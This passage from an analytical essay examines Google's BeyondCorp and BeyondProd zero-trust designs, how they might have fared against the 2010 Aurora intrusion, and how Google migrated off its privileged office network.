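The calculation depends on an accurate inventory. Osborn and colleagues warn that typing errors and missing information can lock employees out, and that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could affect hundreds or thousands of people. To catch such mistakes, Google runs artificial records through the live system and checks that they receive the expected tiers.

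The opposite error, in which a compromised laptop keeps a high tier, is harder to notice. Some of the observed data come from programs on the laptop itself. Malware in full control of the laptop could in principle make those programs report that nothing is wrong, much as the kernel module in Bellovin's example fooled Tripwire. Google also uses sources outside the laptop, such as vulnerability scanners and network equipment, and requires the data to be consistent, which should expose a clumsy forgery. But the laptop would probably keep its tier if an intruder falsified only data that those sources could not check, or left no trace in the recorded fields. A high tier is therefore good evidence that a laptop is well maintained, but much weaker evidence that nobody has broken into it.

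### One request from start to finish

Ward and Beyer illustrate the design with codereview.corp.google.com, a tool engineers use to comment on source code changes and submit those that reviewers have approved. By default, the access control engine admits only employees with managed devices. In the example, the tool's owner also requires the user to be a full-time or part-time engineer, and both the user and the device to have the highest trust level.

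In the version of the article in the CSA 大中华区 collection, with some details from Cittadini and colleagues, a request goes like this:

1. An engineer turns on her Google laptop. In a café, she joins the Wi-Fi like any other customer and does not start a VPN. In the office, the laptop presents its certificate to the RADIUS server and joins the unprivileged network.
2. She opens the code-review tool. Its public name leads her browser to the access proxy, and the laptop presents its device certificate. The proxy can now identify the device but not the user.
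3. The proxy redirects her to the sign-on service. She enters her password and second factor, and the service issues a token and sends her browser back to the proxy.
4. The access control engine checks that she belongs to the engineering group, that her own trust level is high enough, that the laptop is a managed device in good standing, and that the laptop's tier is high enough.
5. If she passes every check, the proxy removes her credentials and forwards the request to the tool. If she fails any of them, it refuses the request. Either way, it logs the user, the device and the information needed to reconstruct the decision.

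Her own trust level can also change. Signing in from a new location, for example, may give her a different level from usual.

The engine repeats its checks for every request. If Google marks the laptop as stolen while she is reading a file, the proxy should refuse her next request once it receives the change, even though her token has not expired. She notices little of this in normal use. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes a browser extension that automatically sends requests for corporate services to the proxy and shows a green icon when the connection is good.

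#### With a stolen password and an unmanaged device

Suppose a thief has learned the engineer's password and tries it on his own computer. He can reach the proxy, which is open to the whole internet, but his computer has no Google certificate. The proxy still accepts the connection so that it can show him a readable page when it refuses him access. The sign-on service requires the engineer's second factor as well as her password.

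If he has tricked her into giving him that too, he can obtain a token in her name. He then passes the checks on the user but fails those on the device, so he does not get into the code-review tool. Bringing his computer to the office would not help, because the RADIUS server would put it on the guest or remediation network.

An attacker could try to impersonate an employee's laptop by copying its certificate, but the copy is useless without the secret key, which can't be copied if it is in a TPM. If the key is in ordinary software storage and the attacker extracts it, the inventory may receive reports of the same certificate on two machines with different serial numbers. If it does, the system lowers both machines' trust tiers.

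The thief may still go unnoticed. Escobedo and colleagues report about 12 million refusals a day for web requests alone, so a few more would not stand out. Security staff would have to look for something more specific, such as an engineer's valid token repeatedly arriving without a device certificate. The thief learns little from the refusal page, though, because Google puts the detailed explanations in a separate portal, and how much of them a person sees depends on the user and the device.

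#### With a managed device that has missed a patch

Now suppose the engineer returns from leave with a laptop that has been switched off for several weeks. Its certificate is valid, she has both sign-on factors, and she is still in the engineering group. But the laptop lacks some noncritical patches, so the trust inferer has moved it to an intermediate tier. She can open some business applications, but the code-review tool requires the highest tier, so the proxy refuses her request for it.

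The portal can show her the reason and how to fix the problem. Once the laptop installs the patches and reports its new state, the inferer raises its tier and the same request succeeds. If the laptop had lacked a critical patch or its antivirus software had reported an infection, it might have been limited to the services that would repair it. Google can deny a lost or stolen device access to everything.

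This gives people a strong reason to keep their machines up to date. Osborn and colleagues report that the share of Google's devices with the latest security patches increased, partly because the company needed much more accurate inventory data, but they give no figure.

### The 2010 attack pattern against this design

Stamos's list of how the Aurora intruders generally worked is a useful test of the design. The outcomes below are inferences from Google's description of BeyondCorp. They assume that everything the intruders want is behind the access proxy and that Google has shut down its VPN. The VPN was still running in 2017, when some employees used it for services BeyondCorp did not support.

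| Step in 2010 | Outcome under BeyondCorp | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trick an employee into visiting a malicious website | Still works | BeyondCorp controls access to Google's applications, not which links people click |
| 2. Use a browser flaw to install malware | Harder for known flaws, still works for new ones | Outdated devices lose access, which pushes users to update, but nobody can install a patch that does not exist |
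| 3. Contact a control server | Still works | Laptops can reach the internet from any network, including Google's unprivileged one |
| 4. Gain greater privileges on the Windows network | Harder | The intruders can take over the laptop, but from the unprivileged network they have few routes to Google's servers |
| 5. Copy the Active Directory password database | Harder | They need a route to a directory server, and cracked passwords no longer open applications by themselves |
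| 6. Enter through the VPN with cracked credentials or a fake user | Fails | There is no VPN to enter, and a user without a managed device cannot reach the applications |
| 7. Steal code, documents or administrators' credentials | Still works for whatever the laptop's user can reach | The requests come from an approved user on an approved device |

BeyondCorp would have done little to prevent the initial break-in at Google. The attackers used a flaw in Internet Explorer that Microsoft had not yet patched, so a well-maintained laptop with a high trust tier could have been just as vulnerable as a neglected one.

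BeyondCorp would have helped in the middle of the attack. The employee in China was on a privileged network, so the intruders could use his machine to approach the developers' computers in California. Under BeyondCorp, his laptop would have had no special route to those computers, and the proxy would have refused his requests for engineering tools if he was not an engineer. Ward and Beyer do not say whether two laptops on the unprivileged network can connect to each other, so the intruders may still have been able to move between machines within one office.

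Google also still had Active Directory. Osborn and colleagues list it among the possible sources for the inventory, and some machines have to be able to administer it. Intruders who took over one of those machines could still attempt the fifth step. The database would be less useful to them than in 2010, but it might still contain passwords for systems outside BeyondCorp.

The last step depends on which laptop the intruders control. If it belongs to an engineer who is logged in, they can send requests through her browser while she works. Her token and the device certificate are both genuine, and the TPM proves possession of the key because the malware is running on the right machine. The access control engine checks every request, and each one passes. The intruders can read the code she can read, and they may be able to submit changes in her name if the tool requires nothing further.

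Under BeyondCorp, Google's intruders would probably have tried sending the malicious link directly to the developers they wanted, whose identities they apparently knew, instead of starting with a colleague overseas. Rose and colleagues expect the same shift under zero trust in general, with attackers mainly targeting accounts that already have access to what they want. In their example, an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and company computer may still be able to open the employee database.

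How much the intruders could take would then depend on how narrowly Google limited each engineer's access. BeyondCorp makes it easier to set narrower limits than the 2009 victims had, but someone still has to decide which repositories an engineer should not see.

The system could also look for unusual behaviour. SecurityWeek's summary of the guide by Rose and colleagues distinguishes "singular" algorithms, which assess each request separately, from "contextual" ones, which also use the user's recent activity. A singular algorithm would miss an intruder who stayed within the engineer's normal role. A contextual one might catch him if he downloaded 50 repositories in a night, but probably not if he read one file at a time during the engineer's working hours. Google's engine can use changes in a user's trust level, but the published examples involve changes such as a new location and do not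 show that it would detect this kind of theft.

Zero trust can block the network routes that intruders use to move laterally from a compromised account or machine, but they can still use an engineer's account to send her coworkers a malicious link. Rose and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that zero trust prevents lateral movement.

Investigators would at least have better evidence than in 2009, because the proxy records every request it handles, including the user and device, in one place. If Google discovered a compromised laptop, it could see from the logs which applications the laptop had used and when, but not which requests came from the engineer and which from the intruders.

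### What the design itself has to trust

BeyondCorp relies more heavily on the control plane so that it no longer has to rely on the office network. Each access decision is only as reliable as the device inventory, the certificate authority, the sign-on service and its user database, and the access control engine and its rules. The applications also have to trust the proxy.

Google designed the system so that an intruder who compromised one part would not always gain access. Cittadini and colleagues argue that even an intruder with the certificate authority's secret signing key would not control access. The intruder could make a certificate for his own laptop, but the inventory would have no trusted record of the device. For similar reasons, Google decided not to publish lists of revoked certificates for its systems to consult. If it suspects a laptop's key has leaked, it lowers the laptop's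 tier in the inventory.

This protection is convincing only if the inventory is accurate. An intruder who could also write to the inventory could register his laptop as a managed device and give it a high tier. Even without the signing key, he could delete the record of an infection from a laptop he already controlled.

An attacker who controlled the sign-on service could create tokens for other users without knowing their passwords. He would still need an acceptable device, but one compromised laptop might be enough unless the rules barred everyone except its usual user from using it. Gaia, whose code the 2009 intruders probably stole, was this kind of service.

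An intruder might gain the most power by compromising the access control engine. Because the first matching rule decides the outcome, one permissive rule near the top of the list could override every restriction below it. The speed that helped Google respond to the Chrome flaw would also help an intruder. Separate teams at Google write the security policy, run the inventory and run the engine. That should make it harder for one dishonest or compromised employee to grant himself access, but it helps less if intruders control accounts on several teams.

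Rose and colleagues discuss this danger in their guide's section on threats to zero trust. They separate the policy engine, which decides whether to grant access, from the policy administrator, which carries out the decision by opening or closing a connection. Anyone who can configure the engine's rules can make unapproved changes or mistakes that disrupt the whole organisation. A compromised policy administrator could give access to a device that should not have it, such as an employee's hacked personal computer. Rose and colleagues recommend monitoring both components and recording and auditing every change to their configuration. These measures work only if intruders who control the components cannot also alter the records.

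Intruders can benefit from read access alone. Rose and colleagues point out that the tool for writing access policies shows which accounts can reach which resources, so attackers can use it to learn whose credentials to steal. Stored network traffic may also help them map the organisation. Google recognised a similar problem when it built the portal that shows users why they were refused access. Depending on the user and device, the portal may replace sensitive details with vaguer ones or just refer the user to the support desk.

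Automated administration gives attackers another way in. A program that manages security settings may log in with only an API key, a secret string, where a person would need two factors. Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker could steal the program's credentials or manipulate it into granting the attacker more access. In 2020, they considered how such programs should authenticate an open question.

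Attackers may also want to stop the system from working. If they disable the policy administrator or the points where it enforces decisions, employees lose access to their tools. Google keeps local copies of the data that the proxy needs and can repair the proxy without relying on it. These repair routes are sensible, but they need at least as much protection as the proxy because they are meant for times when the normal checks are unavailable.

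All of this is more serious if a company's control plane is compromised before it introduces zero trust. The fake employee whom intruders created on the VPN server in 2010 could enter the new user database as a real one. A laptop with hidden malware could enter the inventory as a managed device and receive a certificate and, if its patches were up to date, a high trust tier. The new system would check the intruders' requests against these records and approve them, so even detailed logs would show their activity as approved.

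Google can undo changes to the inventory. Osborn and colleagues describe an emergency procedure in which an extremely small group of maintainers replays a log of changes to restore the device records and trust decisions to an earlier state known to be good. But as with a backup of Active Directory, the company has to know when its records were last good, and intruders must not have altered the log. If intruders were inside before the log began, it may contain no good state to restore. The 2014 and 2016 articles do not describe any search for surviving intruders before Google entered its existing users and machines into the new databases.

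## How Google moved off its old office network

Google has published very little about its clean-up in early 2010, when any search for surviving intruders would have taken place. The move to BeyondCorp is much better documented. Google built a second office network alongside the first and moved its employees' computers to it over several years.

### What Google did in 2010

In the first few months after the attack, Google tightened security around Gaia and added encryption to Gmail. Walker (2022), Google's president of global affairs, said in a speech that the company also worked with the US government to share information about the attackers' methods and the vulnerabilities involved.

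In its published writing on Aurora and BeyondCorp, Google does not appear to have disclosed:

- how many computers and accounts the intruders had used;
- whether they had taken over Active Directory and, if so, whether Google rebuilt it;
- whether all employees had to get new credentials;
- whether engineers checked the source code for changes;
- how Google satisfied itself that the intruders had gone.

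Google may have done all this thoroughly and kept quiet, because describing how it hunts intruders would help future ones. But no company can prove that its network is free of intruders, so Google must have decided at some point that it had looked hard enough. Another company in the same position would probably most like to know how Google decided that.

The best-documented change of 2010 was to employees' computers. Dark Reading, citing a Financial Times report that quoted unnamed Google employees, wrote that Google was moving away from Windows because of the attack. New employees could choose a Mac or a Linux machine. Employees needed permission from senior staff to stay on Windows, and approval from the chief information officer to get a new Windows machine. Google would neither confirm nor deny the report. The employees also gave a second reason for the move, which was that Google had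 told staff before the attack to try to use its own products and was preparing its own operating system, Chrome OS.

iTnews' *Google's plan to kill the corporate network*, a report on talks that Google engineers gave in 2013 at LISA, a conference for system administrators, suggests that the change lasted. By then staff could use a Windows PC only if they made a business case for it, and Google had 43,000 Apple devices, about a thousand more than it had employees. Some Windows systems remained, though.

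By moving away from Windows, Google got rid of many of the machines on which the Aurora attackers' methods worked. Their exploit targeted Internet Explorer, Hydraq was a Windows program, and at the victims Stamos described, the attackers spread by capturing Windows credentials. An employee who switched to a Mac also left behind any malware on the old machine. Of Google's known responses, this came closest to a fresh start, but it applied only to employees' computers. A stolen password or an altered source file would have survived the switch. Attackers can also write malware for Macs. Greg Castle, of Google's Mac security team, told the 2013 conference that people could no longer consider Macs safe. His team collected a billion lines of logs from them every day.

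Google also expanded its security staff. Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online*, which announced a documentary series in 2022, describes a "complete overhaul" of the security team, its strategy and its technical capabilities, with billions of dollars of new investment and thousands of experts. These totals appear to cover all of Google's security work over many years, so they don't show what the clean-up or BeyondCorp cost. Walker says the attack led to Project Zero, a team that looks for undiscovered vulnerabilities in software from Google and other companies. He also says that after Aurora, Google began to warn users when foreign states targeted them.

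Security Boulevard's *Hacking Google* goes further and reports that the Google Security Team "came to fruition" after Aurora. That can't be literally true if it means Google had no such team before, because somebody at Google detected and investigated the intrusion in December 2009. Google's own description of an overhaul also implies that a team already existed.

### Whether Aurora caused BeyondCorp

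BeyondCorp is popularly described as Google's response to Aurora. *A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, a page on a software vendor's website, says that Google began an initiative to rethink its security architecture when the attack occurred in 2009.

Google's best support for this came in 2022, when Walker said in his speech that Aurora had shown that Google and many others in the industry were "doing cybersecurity wrong" by relying on the perimeter. He said the attack helped Google recognise that it had to change its approach, so it launched BeyondCorp. He repeated the argument the following week in *Innovating to Meet the Challenges of Today* (2022), where he acknowledged that the redesign had been expensive and time-consuming.

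Google's engineers Ward and Beyer did not mention Aurora in their 2014 article. They blamed the old model's problems on a more mobile workforce, a greater variety of devices and the growing use of cloud services. They promised further articles on why Google had moved to BeyondCorp as well as how, but neither Osborn and colleagues (2016) nor Peck, Beyer and colleagues (2017), in *Migrating to BeyondCorp*, mentioned the attack.

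In *How Google adopted BeyondCorp*, Google (2019) wrote that the problems with the old model had become clear by 2011. It listed productivity problems first and security problems second, and did not include Aurora in either list. More employees were working away from the office and had to connect through a VPN, which was tolerable on laptops but worse on phones and tablets. Many contractors worked inside Google's offices but needed only a few of its internal resources. On security, some corporate services had moved to outside clouds, vulnerable and compromised devices regularly came inside the perimeter, and Google wanted to respond to attacks faster.

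Shorter descriptions from 2017 have the same emphasis. In *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN, improve security*, Saltonstall (2017) presented the project as a way to give employees secure remote access. The RSA Conference abstract for a talk by Ward and Heather Adkins, one of Google's security leaders, attributed the end of the perimeter to employees' increasing mobility.

The timing fits both versions. Saltonstall, a technical director at Google, dated the start to 2010 in that article, but in a 2018 interview with the podcast Software Engineering Daily he said "2011 or so" and sounded unsure. On either date, the project began soon after the attack and while employees were starting to work on phones and tablets.

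Everyone who told the story had a commercial interest in how it was told. By 2017 Google was offering other companies a version of BeyondCorp's access proxy, and potential customers may prefer to hear about convenience rather than a break-in. Walker spoke just after Google had created a division to work with the US public sector. He was urging governments to replace their old systems, and a hard lesson suited his argument. A planning document from 2010 could settle the matter, but Google doesn't appear to have published one.

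However, the accounts do not contradict each other. When Saltonstall explained the weakness of the old model to Software Engineering Daily, he gave the example of an employee who picks up malware from a malicious website and brings it onto the office network. The intrusion into Google began in much the same way. The engineers probably had Aurora in mind, whether or not they named it.

Aurora was therefore probably one cause of BeyondCorp, and may explain why Google's executives agreed so soon afterwards to a project that would take years. But it is unlikely to have been the only cause. The trouble with VPNs, phones and contractors would have pushed Google in the same direction, perhaps more slowly, and stopping intruders did not require letting employees work from cafés. Linux Magazine's *Beyond the Edge* quotes the project's mission from a talk: to "re-architect corporate services to remove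 any privilege associated with having a corporate address". Achieving that would help both to defend against intruders and to let employees work outside the office.

Even Walker, who draws the most direct connection, describes BeyondCorp as a way to limit what a future intruder could reach. He doesn't claim Google used it to remove the earlier one.

### An empty network beside the old one

Google set up a second network in its final form and moved computers onto it a few at a time. The new network was a VLAN, a virtual network that shares switches and cables with other networks but keeps its traffic separate. Saltonstall told Software Engineering Daily that it was "pretty useless" at first because it had no devices and no special access. Peck and colleagues write that Google also considered tightening the old network gradually, by blocking direct access to one server after another, but rejected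 this because it would have been difficult to coordinate and more likely to interrupt people's work.

Before it could move anyone off the old network, Google needed a way to assign each computer to a network automatically. It adopted 802.1x, a standard that has a switch or Wi-Fi access point make each device identify itself to the network login server. To use it, Google had to create a certificate authority, write tools to install certificates on each operating system, and reconfigure its switches.

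The login server's first rules copied Google's existing network assignments, including their complicated lists of permitted and forbidden devices. The server initially ran in an auditing mode, in which engineers compared its assignments with the old ones, and Google began enforcing them only when few differences remained. Peck and colleagues report that 802.1x took years to deploy fully. Several more years passed before the server could assign computers to networks using inventory data and trust tiers.

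According to Osborn and colleagues, Google's first access policy also copied the old perimeter, with rules based on network addresses. Google applied it to untrusted devices and left access from the privileged network unchanged. The first inventory had only a few sources, most of them maintained by hand. As Google learned more about each device, it gradually replaced the address rules with trust tiers.

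Jan Monsch, one of the engineers who spoke at the 2013 conference, had struggled for two years even to find a way to track how many devices Google had. He complained, iTnews reports, that in most organisations an inventory is a "data dump" that nobody checks. Google had to do what he called "gory" cleaning of its own inventory before it could issue certificates.

Applications moved separately from people. Ward and Beyer describe three stages:

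1. People on the office network connected to the application directly, and people elsewhere used the VPN.
2. People on the old network still connected directly, but everyone else went through the access proxy.
3. Everyone went through the proxy, whichever network they were on.

During the second stage, Google's internal DNS servers returned the application's own address and public DNS servers returned the proxy's, so people could use the same name on and off the office network.

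The teams that owned the applications were responsible for moving them. Google used its traffic logs to decide which applications to move first. Saltonstall gave the example of a financial tool with a thousand users, which would come before a travel-planning tool with a dozen.

Much of the move was fairly easy because most of the heavily used applications already ran in a browser, which is how Google prefers to build software. Once the browser-based applications were behind the proxy, Google began automatically checking computers and moving them to the unprivileged network. Within a year, more than half of them were on it.

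### How a laptop qualified to move

Google's engineers began by comparing job functions across the company with the list of applications that already worked through the proxy. They could then choose groups in finance, sales, legal or engineering whose tools were ready.

They checked these choices against real traffic. Software compared a sample of connection records from every switch in the company with the rules of the new network, and produced a ranked list of the traffic those rules would have blocked. Engineers could trace that traffic to particular users, devices or tasks, and they worked through the list. Ward recalled that his team accumulated "a giant database of stuff that wouldn't work on the new network", according to Desai Tech Solutions' *How Google reinvented security and eliminated the need for firewalls* (2017).

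A sample can miss occasional connections, so Google also installed a monitor on each user's computer. The monitor checked all the computer's traffic against the same rules. In logging mode, it recorded forbidden connections but let them through. In enforcement mode, it blocked them, so the computer behaved as if it were on the new network while remaining on the old one. If something broke, the user could quickly switch back.

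The plan that Ward and Beyer published in 2014 had precise thresholds:

1. Google chose candidates by job, task or location.
2. The monitor ran in logging mode. Google looked for computers on which more than 99.9 percent of the traffic complied with the new rules for 30 consecutive days.
3. Google switched on enforcement mode for computers that had exceeded 99.99 percent over that period.
4. If a computer worked in enforcement mode for 30 days, Google recorded this in the device inventory.
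5. The next time the computer identified itself to the login server, the record strongly favoured putting it on the new network.

A computer therefore needed at least 60 days to qualify, and by the third step the new rules had to block less than one ten-thousandth of its traffic. Saltonstall later described a simpler version to Software Engineering Daily, in which Google simulated a computer's last 30 days of traffic on the new network. If all of it would have worked, Google emailed the user and scheduled the move for seven days later. According to Peck and colleagues, people with urgent work could postpone the move through a web portal.

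These thresholds measured whether employees could keep working, so an infected laptop could pass. The rules governed traffic between the new network and the rest of Google's network, so malware that only contacted a control server on the internet, as Hydraq did, would not have broken them. Malware that tried to reach other machines inside Google might have made the laptop fail, but the laptop would then have stayed on the privileged network, where the malware could do more harm.

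The logs could still have helped Google find intruders. Peck and colleagues say that the logs revealed "unusual, unexpected, and unauthorized" traffic, but they don't say whether any of it was malicious. Engineers also found services that were still running for no clear purpose after Google had supposedly shut them down. Abandoned services are useful to intruders because nobody is likely to be patching or watching them, so finding these improved security, even though the tool was meant to prevent disruption.

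### Software that did not fit, and people who needed exceptions

File sharing was one of the larger obstacles. Many employees kept their files on servers that used NFS or CIFS. The new network blocked both of these older protocols, which lacked the encryption and authentication Google wanted. Google moved home directories to each computer's own disk, with automatic cloud backup, and other shared files to Google Drive or similar services. Some computer-aided design programs depended so heavily on NFS that their users needed special arrangements before they could move.

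Other desktop programs from outside suppliers caused similar trouble. Some connected to a licence server over their own protocol, and others used many network ports or chose them unpredictably. Peck and colleagues describe handling these programs with an encrypted tunnel from the user's computer to a server that forwarded traffic only to the services the program needed.

A 30-day test could miss tools that employees used only at certain times of year. Saltonstall gave the example of an employee who used a reconciliation tool only in December and January. Google moved the employee in June because everything had worked for the last 30 days, and in December the proxy blocked access to the tool. Support staff had to work out why. Google had not expected to need a tool to explain why access was denied, but Saltonstall said it proved vital for expanding the system to the whole company.

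Google allowed several kinds of exception. Employees could consult a list of tasks that did not yet work under BeyondCorp and, with approval, register as users of one. They were then excused from the move until Google fixed it. Google also temporarily opened access from the new network to some essential servers, but only if the team responsible had a definite plan to replace them. Osborn and colleagues report that each exception had an owner and an expiry date, which software enforced. This put pressure on the application's developers rather than on the employees who depended on it.

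Exceptions made the move less disruptive, but each one left some of the old access in place for a while. They also complicated the rules, which made it harder to explain why the system had refused a request. Osborn and colleagues found that announcing too much could lead employees who disliked change to overestimate its effects and ask for exemptions they didn't need. But an easy way to opt out could make people more willing to accept a restriction. Before Castle's team removed Flash, a browser plugin, it offered staff a way to keep it. He told the 2013 conference that Flash came off 94 percent of machines "with barely a whimper".

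At first Google left every newly issued computer on the privileged network until it had analysed the computer's traffic. People who had not yet moved could keep creating work that depended on the old network. Once engineers had dealt with the most common problems, they put all computers on the new network by default, one site at a time, except those of people whose jobs depended on software unsuited to it.

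### Duration, support and cost

Google was still moving people about four years after the project began. In December 2014, Ward and Beyer wrote that the migration was well under way and that most tasks already worked under the new system. In early 2018, Saltonstall told Software Engineering Daily that the migration was "mostly complete". Google wrote in 2019 that it had needed several years just to put most of the basics in place and was still refining them. Google said on a 2020 web page, *BeyondCorp at Google*, that most of its employees used the system every day. None of these statements gives a closing date for the old network.

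Peck and colleagues report that BeyondCorp initially accounted for 0.8 percent of the issues Google's support desk handled. By 2017 its share had fallen to 0.3 percent, even though the system had reached more people. They also calculate that it caused 30 percent fewer support issues than similar large changes to Google's internal computing. They do not name those changes or give the total number of issues, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

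Google worked hard to keep these numbers low. It began with a small pilot close to the project team and expanded first to offices where it had technical experts. It trained a group of support technicians early, and they trained the others. It also ran a publicity campaign, with laptop stickers, articles posted around the offices and sessions where anyone could ask questions. Saltonstall said the migration took about as much work as the design.

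Google reduced its use of the VPN in three steps. First, it limited access to people who had shown they needed it. Next, it removed access for anyone who had not used it for a set period. Finally, it looked at what the remaining users did through the VPN and strongly encouraged them to give it up if the access proxy could handle all of it. Peck and colleagues roughly estimate that the time employees saved easily outweighed the cost of building BeyondCorp, but they publish neither figure.

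The total cost is unknown. Saltonstall told the podcast that the project took many years, many teams and "hundreds of person hours". The last figure must be a slip, since a few hundred hours is only a few months' work for one person. At 2010s salaries, several teams working for years would have cost at least tens of millions of dollars, though this is a guess.

### Neither a fresh environment nor ordinary hardening

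Google set up a new network beside its old one. Whether the new network was a fresh environment depends on what Google built from scratch, what it kept, and what it checked before moving anything across.

| | What Google has described |
|---|---|
| New | The unprivileged network; the certificate authority and device certificates; the combined device inventory and trust tiers; the access control engine; the traffic monitor |
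| Reused or adapted | Employees; most of the applications; the office switches; existing inventory databases and management systems, possibly including Active Directory; the front-end servers that became the access proxy |
| Checked | Whether each application worked through the proxy; whether each computer's traffic complied with the new rules; whether inventory records were accurate; whether a device could store its certificate safely |
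| No published check | Whether computers, user accounts, source code or servers had been compromised before the move |

BeyondCorp did not meet the main requirement for a fresh environment, that the owner admit only checked material. Google did check what it moved, but mostly to see whether it would work. Microsoft's rules for a pristine forest exclude old computers, but Google employees' laptops moved with whatever software they had. The new system also took its information about users and devices from existing databases. iTnews reported in 2013 that Google was implementing the new platform on its existing architecture.

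Peck and colleagues also wanted separate networks so that they could avoid interrupting people's work and the network team could finish without waiting for every application. Those are good engineering reasons, but they have nothing to do with carry-over. If Google had aimed to keep out a surviving intruder, it would have had to avoid connecting the new system to data the intruder might have altered.

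BeyondCorp is therefore best described as hardening in place, although it replaced a whole layer of the environment. Google stayed in operation and kept its staff, code and applications, but changed how employees' computers connected to its systems. This went far beyond resetting passwords and patching laptops, because it removed the privileges that came with being on the office network.

The migration could even have restricted an intruder whom Google had missed. Malware on a salesman's laptop would have lost its direct route to Google's servers when the laptop moved off the old network, whether or not anybody had found it. The migration would have affected malware on a server much less, because it moved only employees' computers.

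This classification covers BeyondCorp, which may not be everything Google did after Aurora. Google may have rebuilt its directory, replaced servers or checked its source code in early 2010 without disclosing it. If so, it would have had less need to look for carry-over later, and a study of BeyondCorp would miss the part of its response that removed the intruders. Google's case is good evidence that a large company can abandon a privileged network while continuing to operate, but it provides very little evidence about how to recover from an intrusion.

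### What made the move possible at Google

Google's own engineers built the access proxy, the inventory system, the monitor and the analysis software, and the core team could borrow specialists in each operating system, in networks and in security. Saltonstall told Software Engineering Daily that few companies had that much to invest. Peck and colleagues were more optimistic, saying that an organisation of any size could apply the lessons if it had solid support from those involved. Both may be right, because a smaller company can now buy much of the technology but still has to sort out its own inventory and applications.

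Google also controlled much of its own software. If an internal web application failed behind the proxy, the team that owned it could change it. This control also helped with the inventory. Osborn and colleagues found that engineers could make in-house and open-source systems report changes immediately, but had to query many outside products at intervals. Most of the programs that took longest to move were ones Google had bought. A company that runs mainly on purchased desktop software would have many more of these programs and less power to fix them.

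Executives supported the project from early on, and Google says the team regularly confirmed their support. This backing let the team ask for work from departments that had other priorities, but it came with what Saltonstall described as a mandate not to break anyone's ability to work. That mandate explains much of the method, including the 30-day tests and the long list of exceptions.

It also explains why the move took so long. Taking that long was safe only if Google's intruders had gone, because the old network stayed in service beside the new one for years. During that time, an undiscovered intruder on a computer that had not yet moved could still connect directly to the servers reachable from the old network.

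## What BeyondCorp did not cover: production systems, software builds and insiders

BeyondCorp controls which employees can open which internal applications. It does not cover the programs in Google's data centres that exchange data whenever a user opens an email. Those production systems hold users' data, and Stamos had listed them among the places the Aurora attackers might go once they had an administrator's credentials.

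Google calls its protection for these systems BeyondProd. It published a white paper about BeyondProd in 2019, according to Google Cloud's *A unified and proven Zero Trust system with BeyondCorp and BeyondProd*. In a version of the white paper updated in May 2024, Google Cloud explains that just as a laptop gets no privileges from being on the office network under BeyondCorp, a program should get none from its place on the production network. The program's access depends on which program it is, where its code came from and what machine it is running on.

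### How one program identifies another

Google divides its applications into small services and runs each one in a container, a package that holds a program and the files it needs. A system called Borg chooses machines for the containers and starts them. It starts more than four billion a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025) in *How Google Does It*. Because Borg keeps moving services between machines, a network address does not reliably identify the program using it. Trusting addresses would also be risky, because an intruder who took over a machine at a trusted address could request data from other machines.

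Each service therefore has its own identity, which it proves with a cryptographic certificate. When one service calls another, the Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS) protocol verifies both identities and encrypts the services' traffic. The receiving service then checks whether the caller may have the data. For example, the front end of a calendar application might have permission to call the calendar database, while a program that shrinks photographs would not.

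The front end has to serve every user, so this rule alone would let it read everybody's calendar. Google therefore requires a second credential, a short-lived ticket naming the user. The front end gets the ticket by passing the user's request to a central authentication service, and must attach it when calling the database. The database checks the front end's certificate, the front end's permission to make such requests, the ticket, and the user's right to see the data, and refuses the request if any check fails. An intruder who took over the front end could presumably misuse the tickets of people using it at the time, but could not simply copy the whole database.

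Google Cloud adds that Google does not use all of these technologies in every part of its infrastructure.

### How a server proves what software it started

These identities offer little protection if intruders control the machine underneath, for instance through malware in its firmware, which can survive a complete reinstallation. Google designed a chip called Titan to address this. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes an arrangement in which the chip sits between the memory that holds a machine's start-up code and the components that run that code, including the main processor.

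When the machine starts, Titan computes a hash of the firmware before the firmware runs. Each layer of software then does the same for the next, up through the kernel. The machine's credential is stored on its disk, encrypted with a key that Titan controls. Titan makes the credential available only if every hash matches a version Google has approved for that machine. Google Cloud explains that a server that has started any other software cannot decrypt the credential. Other machines then do not communicate with it, and Borg gives it no work until an automated repair succeeds.

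The same mechanism helps Google recover from a newly discovered flaw. If researchers find a vulnerability in the kernel, Google distributes a patched version, issues every machine a new credential that only the patched kernel can unlock, and revokes the old credentials. A machine that has missed the update drops out of service. Google can do this even for a flaw in Titan's own firmware, because each firmware version can produce the keys for earlier versions but not for later ones.

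After a break-in, a company cleaning an ordinary network has to find the machines that the intruders altered. With sealed credentials, Google can exclude every machine whose start-up software is wrong, without knowing which machines the intruders touched.

It does not remove the intruders' other footholds, though. The measurements happen at start-up, so they would not reveal malware that later entered through a running program. Google checks the firmware of peripherals such as network cards only where the hardware supports it. Someone with physical access might tap the connection between the processor and Titan and steal the decrypted credential. Google acknowledges this danger and is trying to reduce it with a new industry design. An intruder who controlled the systems that issue credentials and approve software versions might also be able to approve his own software.

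### One code change, from review to running server

Titan can show that a server started the intended operating system, but not that the services running on it contain only the intended code. Google handles that with a check described in Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*. Suppose an engineer wants to change how the calendar database stores reminders:

1. She submits the change to the central repository that holds most of Google's source code. At least one other engineer has to approve it, and so do the owners of the system she is changing.
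2. A central build system turns the source code into a program. It works in an isolated environment, out of reach of the employees who request builds. It also issues a signed certificate that records the source files, the other software that went into the program, the build settings and a hash of the result.
3. An engineer responsible for the calendar database asks Borg to run the new version. Borg's central controller, Borg Prime, consults Binary Authorization, which checks the certificate against a policy written for that service. By default, both the code and its configuration must come from the repository. If they do not, Borg refuses to start the program, even though the engineer has permission to deploy it.
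4. Borg starts the program on a server that has passed its start-up checks. Borg Prime sends the program its ALTS certificate through a channel that the server's own credential secures.
5. A load balancer gradually moves traffic from the old version to the new one, so users notice nothing.
6. At least once a day, an automated process compares running programs with the latest policies and notifies the owners of any that no longer comply.

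The policies are themselves code, so nobody can loosen one without a review. Google keeps readable copies of the source code for at least 18 months, so investigators can trace a running program back to the lines it came from.

With these checks in place, an intruder using one developer's account to add a back door, as people feared in 2010, would need a second engineer to approve the change. Compiling a doctored version on the developer's laptop would not get around the review, because that version would lack a certificate from the build system. Google says code review was part of its culture before Binary Authorization. The new system automatically blocked code that had skipped review from running.

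Several ways around the checks remain:

- The reviewer may approve a back door that looks like an ordinary programming mistake, or the intruders may control the reviewer's account too.
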